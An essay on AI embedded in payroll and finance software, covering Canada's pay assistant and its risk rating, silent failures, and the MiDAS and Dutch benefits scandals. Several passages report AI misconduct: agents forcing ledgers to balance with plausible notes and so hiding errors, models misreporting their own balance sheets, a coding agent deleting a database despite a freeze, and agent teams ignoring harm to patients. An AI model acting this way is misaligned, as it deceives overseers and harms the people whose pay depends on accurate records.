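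A single product can flag problems, draft material and carry out tasks itself. In October 2026, Dayforce announced that it would buy Ribbon, a recruitment software company (Dayforce, 2026). Ribbon's software drafts interview questions and a scoring guide, conducts the interviews, and flags unusual audio, eye movements and response times. Ribbon is used for recruitment rather than payroll, but it shows why a customer learns little by asking whether a product "has AI".

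Product names don't help much either. Dayforce calls its main product the "Agentic HCM Platform" (HCM, or human capital management, is the trade's term for personnel and payroll). The consulting firm Deloitte will help develop payroll controls software on it, according to *Dayforce deepens alliance with Deloitte on payroll tools* (Lagonsin, 2026). A customer can't tell from the word "agentic" whether an agent can change anyone's pay. General assurances about human involvement are also too vague, because a payroll manager needs to know which entries require whose approval. For example, DeSilva (2026), in *ADP*, a commentary from the payroll company of that name, argues plausibly that the next generation of personnel software will depend as much on human judgement as on automation.

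The survey of German-speaking SAP customers suggests that customers may also be slower to use these functions than vendors are to announce them, but it doesn't show how many of those customers let AI change records.

### How AI arrives in an update

Vendors of cloud software run it on their own servers and update it for their customers. A hospital might have assessed the risks of its payroll system when it bought it in 2019. Seven years later, a routine update adds AI that recommends a wage type for each timesheet note. The payroll clerks see only a new suggestion on their screens, and the purchasing staff have no occasion to ask how often the AI is wrong because the hospital hasn't bought anything.

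One vendor's update can reach many employers. When Workday had an outage in November 2026, employees at some 11,500 businesses could not get into their accounts (Phillips, 2026, *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts*). An outage is obvious to everyone it affects, but if an update made the AI slightly worse at classifying overtime, each employer might see only a handful of odd payslips.

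Public Services and Procurement Canada (2024) briefly tested an AI tool called mPersona on public documents such as collective agreements. Because the tool was free, the department awarded no contract. It dealt with a technology chief at another federal agency, who did not disclose his connection with the company behind the tool. The department ended the arrangement when it found out. The test put no employee's pay at risk, but an ordinary tender would probably have included a question about conflicts of interest.

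Payroll customers may not be able to avoid an AI function by refusing an update, because payroll software has to keep up with the law. For example, New Zealand will replace its Holidays Act on 6 August 2028, and Workday plans to launch its payroll product there before then, according to *Workday bringing Payroll to NZ market as legislative change looms* (Shilovsky, 2026). Employers will need the new holiday pay calculations by that date. If a vendor put an AI function in the same update, an employer could avoid the function only if the vendor let the employer switch it off.

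Even then, somebody has to use the switch. About 90 per cent of Ribbon's customers keep the recommended default configuration, according to Dayforce. Many may have considered the alternatives and preferred the default. Still, if customers treat payroll AI the same way, most will leave it on or off as the vendor shipped it. A customer that asks its integrator for advice may not get a neutral answer, because some integrators have a stake in the product. Deloitte, for example, installs Dayforce for customers, and its new alliance also covers joint sales.

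Canada has rules that should cover some of these updates. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must complete a risk questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before putting an automated decision system into production. They must review the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. If Dayforce began recommending corrections to people's pay, that would presumably count as a change, but an official would have to notice it and recognise that the directive applied.

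Officials may find this harder as vendors take over more maintenance. Canada plans nine "cloud extensions" to fit Dayforce to its pay rules, and Dayforce will maintain them as part of its standard service. Alex Benay, who is in charge of federal pay, presented this as an advantage at the March briefing: "This isn't something we'll have to manage." It probably is, given how much trouble Phoenix's custom programs caused. But staff who don't manage a system have fewer chances to notice what has changed in it.

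Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials who don't know the answer to a question on the questionnaire should choose the option with the lowest score, which indicates low risk. Officials are likely to know least about models that vendors supply inside larger products, so this instruction could make the least understood systems look the safest.

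The public may not hear about such a function. Canada's register of government AI leaves out AI embedded in "low-risk commercial products, such as virtual assistants or spell checkers", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Leaving out spell checkers is reasonable, but the government also uses the term "virtual assistant" for the AI that helps its staff correct people's pay.

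### Canada's assistant for pay advisers

The department built this assistant itself to help clear the Phoenix backlog, so it is not strictly embedded AI. However, it does the same kind of work as the AI that vendors are adding to their products, and the department has published an unusual amount about it.

The most detailed account is Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, the department's completed questionnaire. The department first published it in April 2024 and modified the record in March 2025, according to the Open Government Portal. At that stage, the assistant handled acting appointments that had been waiting for more than a year. Each case went through four steps:

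1. Scripts and database queries extract the relevant data from Phoenix. They leave out details that don't affect the calculation, such as the employee's name.
2. The assistant compares the data with collective agreements, directives and the pay centre's own instructions.
3. It writes a summary for the pay adviser, with recommendations and the steps behind them. It might point out, for example, that the salary on file doesn't match the collective agreement.
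4. The adviser checks the summary, corrects it if necessary and decides what to do. The assistant doesn't change any pay itself.

If a clerk should earn C$2,800 a fortnight while she fills in for her supervisor, but Phoenix lists the acting salary as C$2,700, the assistant can find the correct figure in the collective agreement and alert the adviser. But if her manager entered the wrong start date, checking the pay rules won't reveal the error, because the collective agreement doesn't record when she started. This is a serious limitation because data entry caused about two-thirds of the errors that the government's auditors found.

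The department reports that the assistant cut the time advisers spent handling old acting cases by an average of 22 per cent. If that held generally, an adviser could complete about 28 per cent more cases in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.28). The saving is plausible, since advisers had told the department that looking up information by hand was a main obstacle. But the department doesn't state how many cases it measured or what it compared them with. Handling time would also fall if advisers checked less carefully, so the reduction alone doesn't show that searching became faster.

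### "Little to no impact"

On the questionnaire, the department chose "little to no impact" to describe how a decision will affect people's economic interests. Its reasons were that the AI could make operations more efficient and save money, and that settling more cases "could positively impact clients".

Both reasons are benefits, and neither supports the rating. If the assistant helps thousands of people get money they are owed, it has a considerable effect on their economic interests. The department didn't discuss what happens when a recommendation is wrong. Suppose the assistant recommends C$2,700 a fortnight for the clerk's acting job, the adviser agrees, and the appointment lasts a year. The clerk loses C$2,600 before tax. If the recommendation is too high by the same amount, she is overpaid C$2,600 and may have to repay it. The department told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that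 it had stepped up its recovery of overpayments from current and former employees since October 2021.

The answer also seems to have been out of date. The department wrote that the work "may lead to decisions to scale the solution using real data", as if the assistant had not yet used any, but elsewhere in the questionnaire the department describes processing real cases.

A better defence of the rating is that advisers make the decisions and can correct mistakes. The department made a similar argument when it rated the effects as "likely reversible" and "most likely to be brief". Pay mistakes are reversible in principle, but every case the assistant handled had already waited more than a year, and some in the wider backlog had waited more than six years. A clerk whose pay was corrected wrongly would need another correction from the same pay centre. The department itself described the people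 affected as particularly vulnerable.

It did include a "moderate" effect on health and well-being, but this referred to the pay advisers, who would have less tedious work and might be happier in their jobs. It didn't mention the well-being of employees waiting for their pay.

"Moderate" would have been a more defensible answer on economic interests too. It would have made almost no difference to the overall result, however, as the scoring rules in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* show:

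- The assistant scored 54 of a possible 126 points for risk.
- It scored 38 of 46 points for safeguards, or 83 per cent. A system that reaches 80 per cent has its risk score reduced by 15 per cent, which brought 54 down to 46.
- A score of 46 out of 126 is about 37 per cent. That falls within Level II, "moderate impact", which covers 26 to 50 per cent.

Answering "moderate" would have added one point and left the result at about 37 per cent. The assistant would have needed more than 20 extra risk points to reach Level III. The weighting of the questions is also odd. The department got four points for using data from several sources, but a moderate effect on someone's finances would have counted for only two.

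The assistant also received its discount for safeguards even though the department answered "no" when asked whether it had planned a process for people to challenge decisions. The Treasury Board's guidance lists ways to challenge decisions among the requirements for every level. Perhaps the department meant only that it had no special process for AI, since employees can still take pay problems to its contact centre. But an employee who doesn't know that the assistant contributed to her case can't raise it as a possible cause of the problem.

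The level determines which safeguards are compulsory. At Level II, a department may let a system make decisions "without direct human involvement", so the pay advisers' review is the department's own choice. In August 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada still required advisers to review and approve every case.

### From 4,300 cases to 134,000

By January 2025, 30 advisers had used the assistant to process over 4,300 backlog transactions, and the department was testing it beyond old acting appointments, on unpaid leave and executives' acting appointments, according to iNFOnews' *Federal government using AI to tackle Phoenix backlog*. Benay promised that people would always check the results and that the department would not "just turn it over to the AI machine".

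That June he described a different division of work. Machines would take the simpler cases first and people would review them, while advisers kept the difficult ones. The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava'* reported that he hoped AI would process 160,000 cases over the next 15 months through "either partial or full automation". Full automation would be hard to reconcile with having an adviser approve every case, unless he meant only that the software would do all the work before the adviser approved it.

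It is hard to tell how close the department came to this goal. Its Public Services and Procurement Canada progress tracker shows it 9 per cent of the way to 160,000 cases at the end of December 2025. At the March 2026 briefing, the target was 134,000, and the department had reached 83 per cent of it by 26 February. By these figures, the total rose from about 14,000 to 111,000 in two months. The department may have finished several large pieces of software at once, or it may have changed how it counted. The figures count cases the software should be able to close or partly close, not cases it has closed.

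The pay centre's monthly figures show that it processed 28 per cent of transactions through automation in the reporting period to 23 April 2025 and 24 per cent in the period to 25 March 2026. These figures include older automation without AI, and the centre may count a case as manual if an adviser completes it with the assistant's help. The new capacity was not due to go live until June 2026, so its effect may come later.

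In March 2026 the department published a record for another tool, the Compensation Virtual Assistant, which it was putting into production. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) describes a search tool that answers pay advisers' questions by searching approved policies and collective agreements and writing a summary with links to the original documents. This is a narrower job than the first assistant's, since the description mentions searching rules but not reading employees' records. The links are a sensible safeguard because an adviser can check the summary against the rule. They help less if the tool finds the wrong document, such as an expired agreement, because the summary could match that document and still lead to the wrong pay.

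### The missing error rate

The department gives no error rate for the first assistant in its impact assessment, or for the Compensation Virtual Assistant in its public description. In its August 2026 answers to employees, it wrote that AI can make service "faster and more accurate", but gave no figure. Its claim that federal pay is more than 98 per cent accurate covers the whole payroll, which is mostly routine payments, so very little can be inferred from it about the assistant's advice on difficult old cases.

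Outside reviewers have not filled the gap so far. In January 2025 Benay said the department was considering a third-party review and would publish the results. The August 2026 answers list peer review among the required safeguards but give no peer review results. For its March 2026 report, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined documents about the pay centre's use of AI, but the report's main findings concern pay rules, the backlog and costs.

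The department should already have much of the data it needs. In the impact assessment, it committed to recording every recommendation, the version of the system that produced it, and each time an adviser overrode the system. The department could use those records to calculate how often advisers reject the assistant's advice. This would differ from the error rate, because advisers can accept bad advice or reject good advice. To estimate the error rate, the department could have experienced advisers recalculate the pay in a random sample of closed cases, using the original documents and without seeing the assistant's recommendations. Doing the same for cases handled without the assistant would also show employees whether it had made their pay more accurate.

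## How embedded AI could hide a failure

An error rate, like the one missing for Canada's pay assistant, includes only the errors that somebody finds. In payroll and finance, people usually find an error because the software raises an exception, two totals disagree or an employee complains. Embedded AI could weaken all of these signals, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. An AI agent might explain away a difference between two totals, or give wrong answers that look as sound as its right ones. The vendor might update the model without telling customers how its behaviour has changed, or supply the same fault to thousands of them. Another AI system might reject the employee's complaint or approve the first system's work.

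Silent failures already seem to be common, though the evidence is thin. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) looked at 36 AI failures described in court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources, and classed 53 per cent as silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The exact figure deserves little weight because the sample includes Horizon, which was not an AI system. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody has found.

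### A ledger that always balances

Suppose a payment company charges a small charity £350 a month and, by mistake, starts collecting the fee twice. The charity's ledger contains one fee, so at the end of the first month it shows £20,350 in cash while the bank statement shows £20,000. Conventional reconciliation software can't match the second payment to anything in the ledger, so it flags it as an exception. A bookkeeper sees two identical payments, records £350 as money the payment company owes, and asks for a refund.

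Now suppose an AI agent does this work, with instructions to make the books balance. It posts the £350 to miscellaneous expenses and adds the note "additional payment processing charges". The ledger now agrees with the bank, so the software has no discrepancy to flag. In the second month the agent finds its earlier entry and treats the new £350 the same way.

It is useful to compare the agent with a very bad bookkeeper, who ignores every exception for a year:

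| After 12 months | Bookkeeper ignores the exceptions | Agent makes the books balance |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between ledger and bank | £4,200 | £0 |
| Open exceptions | 12 | 0 |
| Money the charity could reclaim | £4,200 | £4,200 |

The charity is £4,200 worse off either way. A new treasurer would see the neglected exceptions on her first day, but she would find the agent's entries only if she read through the miscellaneous account. Horizon's false shortfalls were mostly visible, like the neglected exceptions, because the Post Office expected subpostmasters to pay them.

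People do this too. Accountants call an entry made only to force totals to agree a "plug", and a tired bookkeeper may well use one at the end of a long month. An agent could do it in every account, every month, with a plausible note each time. A well-designed agent might instead recognise the duplicate and ask for the refund itself, so the example shows a possible failure rather than the usual outcome.

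Software developers are already building agents for accounting work. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists one that clears unmatched ledger items by proposing matches and another that resolves errors in accounting entries. Someone can still reject a proposed match, so the risk depends heavily on who approves the entry and what they check before approving it.

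### Reconciling instead of flagging

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in a situation close to the charity's. The models received bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents from invented companies, and had to produce ledger entries and a balance sheet. Of the 710 bundles, 230 contained a planted contradiction, such as conflicting invoice totals, that made a valid balance sheet impossible. In those cases, the models should have reported the contradiction.

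The models detected that something was wrong in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80 per cent). The researchers then ran a smaller experiment in which software checked the model's reported balance sheet by recalculating it from the model's own entries. If the two versions differed, the model received the differences and had one chance to revise its answer.

On the ordinary bundles, this raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points across three model families. But the models got worse at identifying the 23 planted contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 12 fewer, Qwen 3 four fewer and Gemini 3 Flash three fewer. Tumpati and colleagues say this is because a list of differences pushes a model to reconcile the figures when it should question the documents. An instruction to make the books balance would probably have a similar effect.

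The task was bookkeeping, so the result applies fairly directly to finance. But the experiment was small, and the drop of three for Gemini could be chance. The models were also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and the documents were cleaner than a real charity's.

Once a wrong entry is in the ledger, later work builds on it. Frimpong warned about AI output that enters an organisation's records as fact, and an agent that consults its own earlier entries is an example. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents on long tasks patch the current step without rechecking old assumptions, so the results can be "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". In the data analysis tests of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), errors specific to long tasks made up between 52 and 69 per cent of failures, depending on the model. The largest group of these errors was steps that were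 correct in themselves but started from an earlier wrong result. The charity's second month would fit that description.

Agents also often fail to recognise that something has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test that placed agents in 2,250 sessions of general desktop computer work that already contained an error. In the best result, the agent was aware of the error in only 44 per cent of cases. A ledger offers more clues than general desktop work does, such as totals that ought to agree, but the charity's agent has just removed the most important one.

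Some errors leave the totals intact. *Staying on Task* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that checks 20,000 invoice lines against purchase orders and updates the ledger. One possible fault is a slip that shifts every later decision onto the wrong record. If each adjustment were posted to the next supplier's account, the overall total could still be right while thousands of individual balances were wrong.

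The AI failures that make the news are usually much more conspicuous. Iyer lists a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database in 2025 despite a freeze on changes. *Rogue agents* (Gaetano, 2026) collects specialists' stories of agents doing unwanted things. A £350 expense in the wrong account doesn't stop work the way a missing database does.

### Wrong answers that look right

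A hospital payroll clerk who isn't sure about an overtime note may leave a field blank, add a question mark or ring the ward, which lets colleagues see her doubt. A language model can write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, so colleagues may not be able to tell from the explanation that an answer needs checking.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a test of 38 models on a graduate economics exam. When the models had to explain their answers, 86 per cent of the explanations were coherent, but only 58 per cent had correct reasoning. At least 28 per cent of the explanations were therefore coherent but had incorrect reasoning.

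Asking the models again didn't expose the mistakes either. In the version of the exam without explanations, irrelevant information in the questions cut accuracy from 55 to 44 per cent, but the models repeated their answers just as consistently over five rounds. A hospital that ran the porter's timesheet twice and got the same label both times would have learned little about whether the label was right. The exam's error rates don't apply to payroll, because exam questions are harder than most timesheet notes and some of the models were weak. I expect the lack of warning signs to carry over much better, because it comes from the way language models write.

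Supporting documents can mislead in the same way. Tumpati and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Flash chose the right accounts and amount for an entry, it cited the wrong documents 52 per cent of the time. A reviewer who checked only that each entry had an invoice attached would have passed these entries. Telling the model to take more care with citations reduced such errors by 1.4 percentage points.

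Models can also misreport their own work. DeepSeek Chat's ledger entries led to the correct balance sheet for 47 per cent of the ordinary bundles, but the balance sheet it reported was correct for only 7 per cent. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points, while GPT-5 had practically none. In a real enterprise system, conventional software would do the adding up, so this mistake should rarely reach the accounts. It is a bigger concern for the summaries that people read in place of the accounts. For example, a finance manager can't be sure that an agent has explained every difference at the end of the month just because it reports that it has.

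Managers still seem fairly trusting of AI. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports a survey in which 26 per cent of executives also said that internal audits had found AI errors after those errors had reached the board or people outside the company.

### Right in March, wrong in April

A successful trial is weaker evidence about a learned model than about a fixed rule, because the model may do worse on the next attempt.

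In AccountingBench (2025), the research company Penrose had language models close the books of one real software company and compared their work with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* described the results as a sign that language models are poorly suited to accounting that must be accurate. For a larger test, *APEX-Accounting* (July 2026), Benchek, Bennett and colleagues had accounting experts write 160 month-end tasks for ten invented companies, with deliberate traps in the files. Nine models attempted each task eight times.

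The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 per cent of the experts' criteria on average. The models were also inconsistent. One model got everything right in at least one of eight attempts on 21.5 per cent of tasks, but no model got everything right in all eight on more than 2.6 per cent. A customer who tried such a model for one month could easily see one of its good attempts.

Building the model into finance software may not improve its results much. Benchek and colleagues also ran the models in a setup that imitated the one used by Ramp, a finance software company that helped create the test, and scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points on average. Ramp's real product may do better because it has specialised features that the setup left out.

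These results are about as close to real finance work as tests get, but they don't show how many errors would have stayed hidden. The average task had about 14 criteria, and missing one was enough to fail. Some failures would have left totals that didn't agree, which ordinary software would catch.

Small differences in wording can also change an answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that 21 models had a median accuracy of 94 per cent on school mathematics problems, but 78 per cent when a model had to answer every rewording of a problem correctly. In payroll, one porter might write "stayed on for handover" and another "handover ran late", and only one of them might get overtime. Each payslip would look normal, so the porters would notice the difference only if they compared them.

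*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combined both kinds of test. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The researchers built the questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so these scores are lower than a typical set of easy tasks would produce. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters much more for scanned invoices and photographed receipts than for typed timesheets.

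### Updates without a list of changes

When a vendor changes a fixed rule, it can tell customers what changed, for example that the overtime threshold has moved from 40 to 38 hours. When it updates a learned model, nobody knows in advance which notes the new version will label differently, so at best the vendor can publish an average across notes.

Suppose the old model got 400 of the hospital's 10,000 overtime notes wrong, and the new one gets 300 wrong. The vendor can honestly announce an improvement. But the update might have corrected 250 of the old errors and introduced 150 new ones. The porter, after years of correct pay, could be among the 150. A payroll clerk who investigated would find that nobody at the hospital had changed a rule, a setting or the porter's file.

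The direct evidence of unannounced changes is old. Iyer cites a study that measured shifts in the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, when users had no clear information about updates. Bajaj treats silent updates by a model's provider as a distinct type of failure. The risk is greater with embedded AI because there may be two companies between the model and the payslip. The model's provider might update it without telling the payroll vendor, which then could not inform the hospital.

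Monitoring average accuracy may not reveal a failure. Bajaj describes a 2026 study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 per cent over five measurements while the variety of the outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5. A payroll model could fail in a similar way if it began putting unusual notes into the most common pay category. Most staff have ordinary hours, so the average would barely move, and the errors would fall on the few people with unusual claims.

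### One fault at thousands of employers

If 5,000 employers all use one vendor's model for payroll, they can all have the same mistakes, whereas before embedded AI their payroll clerks would each have made different ones.

Suppose 5,000 employers each have 200 staff, and a fault in the model makes one payslip in 500 wrong. A single pay run would then produce 2,000 wrong payslips, an average of 0.4 per employer. If the errors are spread at random, about two-thirds of employers would have none, and only about 300 would have two or more. To most of those who see it, the fault would look like a one-off. The Post Office showed how easily an organisation can dismiss complaints as one-offs, even when it receives all of them.

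A defect in conventional payroll software reaches every customer, as a flaw in an AI model does, but once one wrong payslip is found, the others are usually easier to trace if conventional software caused them.

Sharing a model also lets the vendor correct a fault for everyone at once and spot a pattern that no single employer could see, provided the complaints reach the vendor. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a small-scale example. An AI system examined 247 students on program code and recorded their grades without a person checking them first. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. The 461 graded results drew 23 appeals, 13 of which came from one recurring error. The staff then corrected that error for every affected student, including those who had not appealed.

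That is encouraging, but the students were all in one course, knew that an AI system had graded them, and could appeal to a person. An employee with a wrong payslip might have none of these advantages.

### An AI system answers the complaint

Suppose the porter tells the hospital's personnel chatbot that her pay is $20 short. The chatbot checks the system of record, which wrongly lists her last two hours as ordinary time. It then gives a clear and otherwise accurate explanation of how 42 ordinary hours come to $840, and closes the case.

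The chatbot can make this mistake if it relies on the same record as the payroll system, even if the two use different models. A human adviser could make it too, but she might remember that three other porters had rung that morning about handover time. A chatbot that treats each conversation separately has no such memory unless somebody builds one.

A vendor could also use a second AI system to check the first. This can work very well when the checker has the right answers. Benchek and colleagues graded their accounting tests with a language model that had a marking scheme from the experts who set the tasks. They compared 1,687 of its verdicts with those of human graders. The model wrongly passed 28 of the 867 criteria that the graders had marked as unmet, or 3 per cent. Germer (2026) wrote *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* after recent failures by large firms to control false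 AI output, but the claim in the title seems too strong given this result. However, there is no marking scheme for a company's monthly payroll, and a checker that sees only the ledger and the agent's note about "additional payment processing charges" has little evidence of an error.

Using a model from another company may add less independence than it appears to. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the items that 105 models named in 20 categories with those that people named. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers but only 36 per cent of people's. When the category was trees, 95 per cent of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31 per cent of people's. The study tested word choice on questions with no right answer, so it doesn't show that models make the same accounting errors. But it is a reason to test whether they do before treating agreement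 between two models as confirmation.

### Teams of agents

Splitting a job among several agents creates a further problem, because each may leave the checking to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In one experiment, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

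The researchers chose goals that no program could meet at the same time, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and catching 27 of those cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

In each team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight others. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs, or 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

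Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, justify it or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. Whether the agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification.

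The same thing could happen in finance. One agent matches payments, another posts entries and a third writes the monthly report, all under pressure to close the books on time, and none checks why the charity pays the same company twice. This is an inference, because the study had no accounting task and used only Claude models. Its results also varied a lot between tasks. When the agents built a news recommender instead, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well. Vendors and customers therefore can't predict how a particular team of agents will behave from this study or from a single good test.

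### Errors that AI could bring to light

AI could also find many errors that people miss. Suppose 100,000 ledger entries contain 100 errors. An AI system catches 80 of them and also flags 1 per cent of the correct entries, making 1,079 flags. Only about 7 per cent of the flags are real errors, so staff might well complain about the false alarms, but they would expect to find only about one error if they checked 1,079 entries at random.

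The figures are invented, but the 80 per cent detection rate is close to the share of planted contradictions that the models in *FinBalance* recognised. Real errors are probably harder to find than planted ones. Human checking does not set a very high standard either. *AuditBench*, another test of language models, starts from the observation that auditors frequently miss errors in financial statements despite extensive checks.

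Software that looks for two payments with the same date, amount and recipient should easily catch the charity's duplicate fee. Software that looks for unusual amounts might catch it in the first month but not in the twelfth, because by then £350 a month in miscellaneous expenses would look normal.

There is some evidence that AI helps with accounting. In research that MIT Sloan describes, accountants who used AI software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12 per cent more detail. They also moved about 8.5 per cent of their time from data entry to work such as quality checks and communication. More detail would help the charity, because an extra £350 is easier to notice under "payment processing fees" than under "miscellaneous". But faster closing and more detailed ledgers don't show that the books were more accurate, and the software assisted the accountants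 instead of replacing them.

Very small organisations may be able to go further. In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (2026) set out to show that Claude could balance the books of a business with revenue of about $20,000 a year. The owner of a business that size can recognise almost every transaction and would probably notice an invented explanation, but nobody at a hospital knows its accounts that well.

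AI may be most useful for reading records that nobody has time to read. A language model could probably have sorted through Fujitsu's incident records on Horizon in days and grouped similar complaints from branches that had no contact with each other. But it would have had to read the engineers' descriptions closely, because a model that summarised only the labels on closed cases could have repeated Fujitsu's habit of blaming the user.

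## When human review is a real check

Organisations usually promise that a person will make the final decision, whether an AI system is making errors or finding them. Canada's pay advisers, for example, must approve every recommendation from their AI assistant. Human review means that a person checks an automated output before or after it takes effect. It is a real check only if the reviewer has the information to see that an output is wrong, the time to look at it, the competence to judge it and the authority to overrule it.

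Suppose the hospital's payroll model labels the porter's last two hours as ordinary time, and a clerk has to approve the label. She needs information, time, knowledge and the freedom to disagree, and lacking any one of them can make her review useless. If her screen shows only the porter's note and the label, she can't tell what happened on the ward. If she has 600 notes to approve in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has 45 seconds for each, which is enough to read the note but not to phone the ward. She also has to know how the union agreement treats handover time, and she must be free to change the label without her manager treating every change as a delay.

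### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for benefit fraud. According to GovTech, MiDAS decided many cases without any human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, including some that dated back to 2007.

Like Robodebt, it averaged income, using the quarterly wages that employers reported. Suppose a carpenter earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims $300 a week in benefits for the other eight. Her wages average $500 a week over the quarter, so she seems to have hidden eight weeks of work.

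The agency would then want its $2,400 back. The Associated Press (2017) reported that it also charged interest and penalties of two or four times the overpayment, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. With the higher penalty, the carpenter would owe $12,000 before interest. She might not know that anyone had asked her for an explanation. Another Associated Press (2017) story described a class action alleging that the system sent its questions to online accounts where people never saw them.

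In its final review of MiDAS cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It also reversed 44 per cent of another 22,589 cases, which the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from earlier in the review, when the state had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 computer-decided cases it reviewed (Associated Press, 2017).

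The investigators may be part of the reason the error rate was about half as high in the cases referred to them, but the agency didn't choose those cases at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Even after a person had been involved, the agency could not defend 44 per cent of the fraud findings, or about 9,900.

An interim count helps to explain why. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement by May 2017 and reversed 6,872. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the finding had relied on averaging wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. So about a third of the re-examined findings were reversed for this reason. An investigator who checked the carpenter's average would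 have found the arithmetic correct. She needed a weekly breakdown from the employer, but the agency said employers were often reluctant to provide one. She also probably could not have rejected a method her own agency had adopted.

Another 15 per cent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which suggests that more contact before the accusation would have prevented some of the errors.

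According to the agency, most of the fraud findings reversed in its full review involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. Those findings were still errors, because a mismatch in wages is not evidence of intent.

In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting from these claimants until staff had reviewed and confirmed each case. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases*. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that by February 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people and was still looking for about 500 others. A $20 million class action settlement followed, nearly nine years after the claimants' ordeal began, according to an explainer from the University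 of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. It pays in advance, using estimates, and may ask for proof later. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

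A score without reasons can lead an official to search a file until she finds something. Suppose 20 per cent of all applications contain a small paperwork mistake, and officials check 1,000 high-scoring ones. They will find about 200 with mistakes even if the model is useless, so it will appear to work. They could test the model by also checking 1,000 random applications, but an official with a pile of high-risk files has no reason to do that on her own initiative.

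Parents had to repay their entire benefit over small mistakes because of an all-or-nothing rule. For example, a parent with childcare costs of €10,000 might receive €8,000 in benefit and be expected to pay the other €2,000 herself. If she could prove payments of only €9,500, a proportional rule would entitle her to 80 per cent of that, or €7,600, and she would repay €400. Under the tax administration's reading of the law, she was entitled to nothing and had to repay €8,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019.

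An official could therefore check the file carefully, correctly find a gap of €500, and still send a ruinous demand, because she had no authority to ask for a proportionate amount. A fairer risk model would have changed which families faced the rule, but it would not have fixed that problem. The model was also only one route to an accusation. Investigators pursued whole groups of parents who used childcare agencies under suspicion, so it is hard to say how many families' troubles began with a risk score.

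Some families lost their homes or spent years in debt. The authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though people disagree about how often the benefit debts were the cause. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

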